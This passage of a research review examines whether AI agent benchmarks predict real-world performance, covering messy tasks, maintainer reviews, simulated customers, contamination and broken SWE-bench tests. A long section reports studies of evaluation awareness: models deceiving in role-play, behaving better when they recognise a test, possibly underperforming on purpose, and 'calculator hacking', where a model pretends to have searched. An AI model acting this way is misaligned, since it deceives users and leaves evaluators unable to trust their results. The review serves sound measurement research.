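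The sparse requests also cover only the start of a conversation. Developers in the original sessions could reply when an agent misunderstood them, but agents in the experiment received one request and could not ask questions. The 381 tasks are also unusual because the researchers chose reports that contained every kind of information. An average report has less to remove, so it would probably lose less.

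The models' ranking mostly held. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, but 19 of the 21 pairs of models kept their order, a Kendall correlation of 0.81. Only one point separated MiMo V2.5 Pro from Qwen3.7 Plus on the original reports, so a small change could reverse their order. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the averages in their results imply a shift of only 1.5. It would be unwise to choose between models this close based on either version of the test.

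### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A programmer who changes a shared project usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it. SWE-bench replaces this review with tests. Maintainers also care about whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it breaks something that the tests don't cover.

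In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and approved only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them years earlier. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

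Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Adjusted approval rates were 24 points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Better tests could catch some of these functional failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and leading agents' scores fell by about 11 to 17 points.

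Both scores are for the same code changes, so the gap must come from the different standards rather than from the difficulty of the tasks or the agents' behaviour. The review was still somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

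METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, produced an even lower figure. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

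The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. The earlier one required agents to write tests, and its human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, against about 17 in the later one. A small correction gives an agent fewer opportunities to break a project's conventions. The projects in the earlier study also have unusually high standards, so hidden standards might lower an agent's score much less when it writes a short script for one person.

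Grading by tests alone may also affect how agents rank. In the later study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61 and 60 of the 95), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A company that has to maintain its code for ten years could reasonably prefer a different agent from a company that only needs the code to work.

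### Copied websites and live ones

Web benchmarks often use copies of websites instead of live ones. WebArena runs its own versions of sites such as a shop and a forum, and REAL imitates popular commercial sites. Evaluators can reset these copies after every run, and an agent can cancel an order without affecting a real customer. On a live site, the agent may encounter a cookie notice, a login page, a check meant to block bots, or a layout that changed overnight. The correct answer can also change, for example when the cheapest flight sells out.

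*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and concluded that earlier published results had been too optimistic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live sites, because the tasks and the marking also differed from those of earlier benchmarks. Since an evaluator can't check a live shop's database for an order, the study's automatic method used a language model to judge the agent's run, and it agreed with human judges about 85% of the time. If the model misjudges 15% of runs, nearly always in the same direction, judging errors alone could shift an agent's score by almost 15 points.

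Researchers could separate these causes by adding one disturbance at a time, such as a cookie notice or a moved button, to a copied site while keeping the task and the database check the same. That would show the effect of each disturbance, but not how often agents encounter it on the real web.

### Simulated customers and real people

Replacing τ-bench's simulated customer with a person is a fairly well-controlled experiment, because the agent, the tasks, the database and the answer check can all stay the same.

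In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. The researchers conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

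Simulated customers differed from people much more in how they communicated than in how often agents succeeded with them. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with simulated customers and with people at each level. The average difference was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer, and 8.1 points between two groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched people's, while the human groups scored 87.4. Another model, Qwen3-235B, sounded much more like a person (60.8), but its average difference in success rates was slightly larger (11.7 points), so making a simulated customer sound natural doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate.

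Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With human participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

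That difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with the simulated one.

Chance probably accounts for some of the first difference. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs. The same argument doesn't explain the second difference, because the agent averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks, and a second set of runs would be more likely to move the 60% tasks up than down. But each level contains only three tasks, so one odd task could have a large influence.

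The results also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant when Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, the success rate was 33.4%. These differences are larger than the overall gap between simulated customers and people, so a single "human" success rate could mislead a shop whose customers differ from the participants.

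Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers can't tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the benchmark in training. Either way, updating the simulated customer may raise agents' scores by several points even if the agents haven't improved.

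The people in both studies were participants acting out a written instruction, with none of their own money at stake. They may have been more patient than real customers. They may also have forgotten part of the instruction, which would cause the agent to fail the database check even if it had made no mistake. The experiments show what changes when a person plays the customer instead of a model, which is only part of the difference between a benchmark and real customer service.

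### Do stronger models absorb the mess?

One reply to these findings is that they will soon be out of date. A stronger model should be better at interpreting vague requests, ignoring irrelevant files and following a project's conventions, so the gap between clean and messy tasks should close as models improve.

For forecasts, whether the performance gap between tidy and messy tasks grows matters more than whether it closes. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple projection of when models will reach a time horizon of one month. That date comes about 0.6 years later if the true horizon is half of what they measured, but 4.8 years later if horizons take twice as long to double. Mess that lowers every model's performance by a constant factor would therefore cause a much shorter delay than mess that slows improvement. Models improved equally on METR's messier and tidier tasks, which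 suggests the shorter delay, but those data end in May 2025.

The maintainers' reviews are weak evidence of the opposite. Adjusted approval rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores (standard error 5.5), so the gap may have been widening. METR considers this only suggestive. When the researchers kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn it was reversed. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which also suggests learning.

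Kim and colleagues' more recent results, from August 2026, don't settle the matter either. Across all seven models, the stronger ones didn't lose a smaller share of their scores than the weaker ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, lost 15% of its original score, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%. Within a family, though, the larger model lost a smaller share than the smaller one. The larger DeepSeek model lost 15% and the smaller 16%, while the larger MiMo model lost 10% and the smaller 16%. Differences between companies' training methods could easily hide a modest benefit of size. The experiment also left out the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which the reply is mainly about.

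The reply is more convincing when the information an agent needs is available somewhere than when it is missing. A stronger model can learn a project's conventions by reading its code, and it can use the dates to work out which of three headphone orders a customer means, but it cannot recover a delivery date that the courier never recorded. In the tool experiments in the previous section, recent models likewise coped well with poor names but badly when part of a tool's output was missing.

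In that case, a capable agent can ask the customer or pass the request to a member of staff. An agent can't do either in SWE-bench or its rewritten version, and it has no reason to in a clean refund task, so an agent that would have asked gets the same score as one that would have made up a date.

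## Do agents behave differently when a test looks artificial?

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a test may act differently than it would on a real task, so its results could fail to transfer even if the test and the real task were equally difficult and messy.

### Tests of conduct and tests of ability

A refund task can test an agent's ability, such as whether it correctly calculates a £192 refund. It can also test the agent's conduct, such as whether it admits a mistake to the customer, or refuses to pay more than £200 without approval when the customer pleads.

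An agent that recognises a test still has to do the calculation correctly. But admitting a mistake takes no special skill, so an agent that thinks the tester wants honesty can easily be honest just during the test. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it treats customers.

An artificial-looking test can also make an agent behave worse than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has realised that its actions have no consequences. For example, an agent that knows the customer is imaginary may see no harm in making up a delivery date. They add that ability tests can also give wrong results if a model deliberately underperforms or uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

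A model's behavior may also depend on the apparent purpose of the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. That gap alone doesn't show that the suspicion changed the response, because more harmful requests probably look more like boundary tests.

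### What gives a test away

A clean refund corpus contains many clues that it is artificial. The orders may be numbered from 1 to 100, the customers may never misspell anything, and every refund that needs approval may be for exactly £201.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. The model's reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It labelled all of the roughly 3,000 SWE-bench transcripts as tests, even though the benchmark's problem reports and code are real. The experiment didn't vary names separately, so it is unclear how much a neutral vocabulary adds to these clues.

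Realistic details may not stop an agent from suspecting a test if the task itself is unlikely. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios that give an agent an opportunity to misbehave, and found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model has good reason to be suspicious. The institute argues that such a test can still be representative if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

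### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

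This shows what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted during a task such as issuing a refund. Asking may also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models answered honestly. The choice of transcripts can also distort the result. All the models tested for this judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a model may partly be recognising which model wrote the text.

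Researchers can also check a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

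The third method is to train a classifier, usually called a probe, on the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt). Heidari and colleagues' probes separated tests from real conversations in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, as the correlation was always below 0.19.

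A probe may also detect a prompt's format instead of whether it is a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. When she rewrote real requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. The figure fell to 7.2% for a second probe, trained on examples that varied format and purpose separately. The study used one small model, and all its conversational tests came from one dataset, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

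Recent models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the newest model tested from each of three companies scored best in its family, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Companies also report on test awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. The review also reports that Claude Mythos has shown test-aware behaviour without any sign of that awareness in its written reasoning. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model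 mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Rewriting a test to look real

If recognition changes conduct, making a test look real should change it too. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried this with 371 role-play prompts. A typical one describes a character with a reason to lie and asks the model to answer as that character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven shorter, more conversational versions of each prompt, and a probe chose the one that looked most like real use. Six models then answered both the original and the rewrite, and other models judged whether each answer was honest, deceptive or a refusal. These are the shares of deceptive answers, calculated from the published counts:

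| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% |

On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The ranking also changed, with GPT-OSS 20B going from third least deceptive model on the original prompts to most deceptive on the rewritten ones.

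Xiong and colleagues found that models were more honest when the prompts looked real. This is evidence against their conclusion that benchmark scores are optimistic upper bounds on how trustworthy a model is.

Rewriting also changed the task, which is a larger problem. In one original prompt, Claude plays an employee who has missed a deadline, and the manager asks why. Claude blamed technical problems, which counted as deceptive. In the rewrite, a user says that they missed the deadline and asks what to tell their manager. Claude advised taking responsibility, which counted as honest. A model could reasonably lie when playing a character but not advise a person to lie, even if it thought both prompts were tests. The researchers chose this pair as an example, although they had checked all the rewrites by hand for changes of intent.

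Their control doesn't rule this out. When they altered sentences at random instead, the probe classified 15.1% of the prompts as real, close to the 14.8% for the originals and well below the 26.4% for the chosen rewrites. So choosing rewrites with the probe affected the probe's scores, but they don't report how the models behaved on the randomly altered prompts. The probe still classified nearly three quarters of the chosen rewrites as tests, so it is also doubtful that recognition explains the whole change in behaviour.

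A more informative control would turn the role-play into a request for advice but keep the headings and formal wording of the original. If deception fell just as much, the change of role would be the likely cause.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change, which was adding a statement about the situation to the prompt. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with and without such a statement. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without a statement, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response.

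These two statements did not have opposite effects, as we would expect if models simply behaved better whenever they believed they were in a test. Perhaps both only make the answer seem important. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points but made almost no difference on average.

Models may not believe instructions that say they are talking to real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such instructions still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%.

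### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Some studies compare responses that show awareness of being tested with responses that don't. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), QwQ-32B carried out 16% of harmful tasks when it was test-aware and 39% when it wasn't. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 15% and 46%. But the two groups contained different prompts. For QwQ-32B, 57% of the test-aware cases were hypothetical, compared with 39% of the others, so the prompts could have caused both the awareness and the refusals.

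Keeping the prompt the same and changing the model's internal activity is a better test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This is fairly good evidence that the model behaved better in those tests because it recognized them. It isn't conclusive, because a model that can't represent suspicious content may also be worse at recognizing that a request is wrong.

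Other results conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, researchers at AISI and the company Goodfire concluded that stated awareness of being tested inflates measured safety.

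Both may be right about the models and benchmarks they used. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to awareness across models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. So a model that is good at spotting tests may not behave differently in them. The effect has to be measured for each model and each kind of behavior, and a high detection score alone is weak grounds for rejecting a result.

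### Tests built from real conversations

Researchers can avoid many of the clues that a test is artificial by starting with real user messages. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation, and used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

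They then tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference. The table's middle column shows how often it labelled a transcript as a test when asked, and the last column shows how often its reasoning mentioned an alignment test without prompting.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
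| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as the real ones. The SWE-bench row shows why the measurement methods disagree, since GPT-5.2 always identified the benchmark when asked but never suggested unprompted that it might be in an alignment test.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation predicts how models behave, which is the more important question. They used it to forecast how often new models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and checked the forecasts after release. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 and Challenging Prompts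 in 7.

Challenging Prompts also came from real users, so this isn't evidence that realistic wording improves forecasts. The main difference is that OpenAI had selected those prompts because they had caused problems, while the simulation used an ordinary sample.

The simulation was less impressive when compared with a guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this guess in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", where it predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

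Replaying a recorded session with a new model is difficult when the agent uses tools, because the new model may request a file that the old one never opened. Running the new model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses for coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool calls, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

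A failure that occurs once in 10 million real conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million, so evaluators still have to invent tests for it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to make invented tests more convincing. A copy of the model under test can criticise each simulated event before it happens, and evaluators can run coding tests inside the kind of software that agents normally use. Doing both increased realism more than either did alone, but a test can seem real to the model and still contain a situation that no user would create.

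## Are real-world corpora more valid?

Suppose the shop in the refund example gave researchers every request it received last December. The customers, records and mistakes would all be real, but the corpus would reflect one company's rules and include many requests to return Christmas presents. It would be good evidence of how an agent would have performed in that shop that month, but it might be no better than an invented corpus at predicting performance in a bank, or in the same shop in June.

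Real tasks also tend to come in clusters. SWE-bench has 2,294 problems, but they come from only 12 software projects, all written in Python. Problems from one project share code and conventions, so an agent that solves one is more likely to solve another. According to a formula from survey statistics, n tasks carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With an average of 191 problems per project and an assumed correlation of 0.1, SWE-bench would provide about as much evidence about other Python projects as 115 independent problems, and no direct evidence about other kinds of work.

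### Tests that don't match the task

Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench for the original fix, not to match the issue report, so the tests may require behavior that the report doesn't mention.

OpenAI tried to fix this in 2024. Three expert software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The tests or the description had a serious fault in 59.4% of these problems.

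The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a detail the description didn't state. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

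The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones its model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

This choice of problems also means the audit mostly looked for overly strict tests. Agents tend to pass problems whose tests are too lenient, so those problems are unlikely to be among the failures. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions suggests that lenient tests are common too.

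In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit behind that decision, used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true figure could be higher, since nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny. But the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

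Broken tasks can evidently raise a score as well as lower it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 completed tasks, but by these counts only 482 to 531 of the tasks were sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these probably had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it in training.

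OpenAI explains that programmers wrote the original reports, code and tests to collaborate, often through long discussions, and that this material doesn't always form clean, isolated tasks. To address these faults, it now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people judge these benchmarks, but it had created one of them and recommended the other, so the audits count against its own earlier judgement.

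### Answers that models have already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. Public real-world tasks are especially prone to this because the problem, the discussion and the solution were all online before the benchmark existed.

OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix word for word. GPT-5 had been given the correct solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

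This shows that models have memorized some of the problems, but not how much that raises their scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. The model recalled in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

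Memorization is particularly useful when a test accepts only one solution, and may matter less when it accepts many. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write how-to procedures, using procedures from web pages as references. Deliberately contaminating the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score by only about 3 points. The marking looks for errors that would prevent a person from reaching the goal, so reciting the original wording doesn't in itself raise the score. Larger models may remember more and gain more.

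An over-strict test affects all agents' scores equally as long as none of them has seen the answer, but contamination helps whichever model has seen the most, so it can change the ranking. Faulty tests, like bugs in a generated oracle, can also create a false effect of task length, because a longer task has more requirements that the description may leave out.

Designers of synthetic corpora can generate new tasks. Researchers with a real source can collect tasks newer than the model's training data, but those tasks protect the test from contamination only until someone trains the next model.

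### Which work becomes a benchmark

Benchmarks are easiest to build from work that is public, cheap to collect and checkable by a program, such as repairs to open-source software. A difficult negotiation with a supplier meets none of these conditions.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting imbalance by using GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks matched management, where 88% of the work is digital, and only 0.3% matched legal work, which is 70% digital. Interpersonal skills were largely absent. Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than economic importance does, because researchers prefer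 work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to verify.

The 43 benchmarks include many invented ones, so this bias isn't peculiar to real corpora. But using real tasks offers no protection from it. SWE-bench's problems touch 13.0% of the study's categories of work, while the 220 tasks that experts wrote for GDPval touch 47.8%. (A single task is enough for a category to count, so the second figure shows that GDPval is broad, not that its mix of tasks is right.)

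After benchmarks are built, researchers still select which benchmarks and tasks to use. In the study of benchmark subsets described earlier, Ndzomga left out two benchmarks because they didn't provide a clear pass or fail for each task. Cost also gives researchers a reason to prefer tasks that finish quickly. One run of an agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600.

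A corpus can also be judged by standards other than employment, such as how people use agents. If people mainly give agents programming work, a corpus full of programming could match that use while badly misrepresenting the labour market. *JobBench* (2026) uses a third standard, selecting the work that experts most want to delegate, which may not be the work with the highest economic value. Researchers can write tasks to fit whichever standard they choose. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started from the skills that occupations require and looked for tasks that covered them. The existing tasks came from a simulated software company, so the researchers created new ones, particularly in writing and design.

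Privacy causes a different kind of selection, because a company often can't publish the work its agents do. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the long instructions that developers write for working agents. The instructions came from 50 agents, ten of them from industrial systems that had already carried out 120,000 services for users. To avoid leaking personal data, the benchmark left out the users' requests. GPT-4o wrote new requests, which people then rewrote to resemble real ones.

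A company can test agents on its own private data, as OpenAI did when it replayed 1.3 million conversations, but outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust the company's account of the tasks. Publishing the data would let them check, but the tasks may then end up in the training data of later models, which can contaminate those models' results.

### Real instructions with no comparison

Many developers keep a file in their project with standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to name things and when to write tests. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with 6,541 changes that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made to 268 public projects. For each instruction, a language model wrote a small program to check whether a change complied with it. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the changes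 it applied to.

This figure doesn't show how much the instructions influenced the agents. If a file asks for names in the style "refundAmount", and the agent would have used that style anyway, the study still counts its behaviour as compliance. An instruction's effect is the rate at which agents do something with the instruction minus the rate without it, and the study measured only the first rate. The instructions added about 5 percentage points if agents would have behaved the same way 55% of the time without them, but about 50 points if that default rate was 10%.

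Voria and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it is less serious for their study because they selected explicit, concrete instructions, which tend to be project-specific. That is reasonable for unusual rules, but a project can also state a common convention explicitly.

The study also covers only part of what developers ask for. The researchers found 14,902 candidate instructions but could check only 2,053 of them, or 13.8%, against real changes. For example, an instruction to run a particular program before finishing may leave no trace in the files. Half of the checked instructions applied to three changes or fewer, which helps explain why agents appeared to always follow 54% of them and never follow 37%.

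The checking programs were unreliable too. One of the researchers examined 94 of them and found that 67 implemented the instruction correctly. Some were too strict because they treated an example in the instructions as a requirement. Many reported compliance unless they found a violation, which could make them too lenient. Nobody knows which error is larger. So a corpus of real instructions and real code can still rely on invented and faulty checks.

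The study also doesn't establish which agent follows instructions most reliably. Copilot complied 66.0% of the time, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, but each agent worked on different projects with different instructions. A clean benchmark avoids this problem by giving every agent the same tasks.

Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the effect of instruction files. Files written by developers slightly increased agents' success at resolving problem reports, while files written by language models slightly reduced it. But the experiment measured success at the task rather than obedience to each rule.

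The effect of length is just as hard to isolate in real material. Qi and colleagues found that models did worse as instructions got longer. But longer real instructions probably also contain more rules, exceptions and tools, so length alone may not be the cause.

### Adding control to real material

Some researchers try to keep the advantages of real material while gaining more control over the task. Chang and colleagues use procedures from the web, and Qi and colleagues use instructions for working agents. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks around files collected from the web, and *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from published skills (sets of instructions for agents).

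| Corpus | What stays real | What people or models add | What the filters or rules exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Everything | The steps of the procedure | A more specific goal and a list of materials | Procedures that depend on named entities or a software interface, or that have fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps |
| AgentIF | The developers' instructions | Users' requests and the answer checks | All real users' requests |
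| WorkBorne | 98.8% of the files | The worker, the task, its wording and the marking criteria | Tasks that need only a simple operation |
| SkillForgeBench | The skills, web files and examples of forum users' phrasing | The scenario, the request and the marking criteria | Skills that need private services or a graphical interface |

None of the four keeps a whole task, meaning a request that somebody made, the files they had and a result they accepted. WorkBorne's tasks are "transitions" between real files. A language model picks two groups of files and works out what job might lead from one to the other, so the transitions are not recorded edits. In one example, it paired a library that schedules reviews with a flashcard program and set the task of adapting the library to work in the program. Both pieces of software are real, but there is no evidence that anybody needed the job done.

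WorkBorne is also a source of training data, not a benchmark. After training on successful attempts at its tasks, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 43.1% to 61.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. This shows that the tasks are useful for training, which they can be without being typical. Zhou and colleagues describe most daily tasks as shallow and set out to find longer ones.

How2Everything keeps details that a designer might not think of. One of its procedures, for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment, includes a 30-day wait for the other owners to say whether they want to buy. A model's version left out the wait, which the marking correctly treated as a critical failure. But the cleaning removes much of what makes a workplace procedure difficult. The filters would probably reject a refund procedure that named the shop's software and the buttons to press. The procedures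 are also limited to 15 steps, which is too few to test whether the decline that Panda and colleagues measured over 95 steps occurs in real procedures. And models only have to write the procedures, not carry them out.

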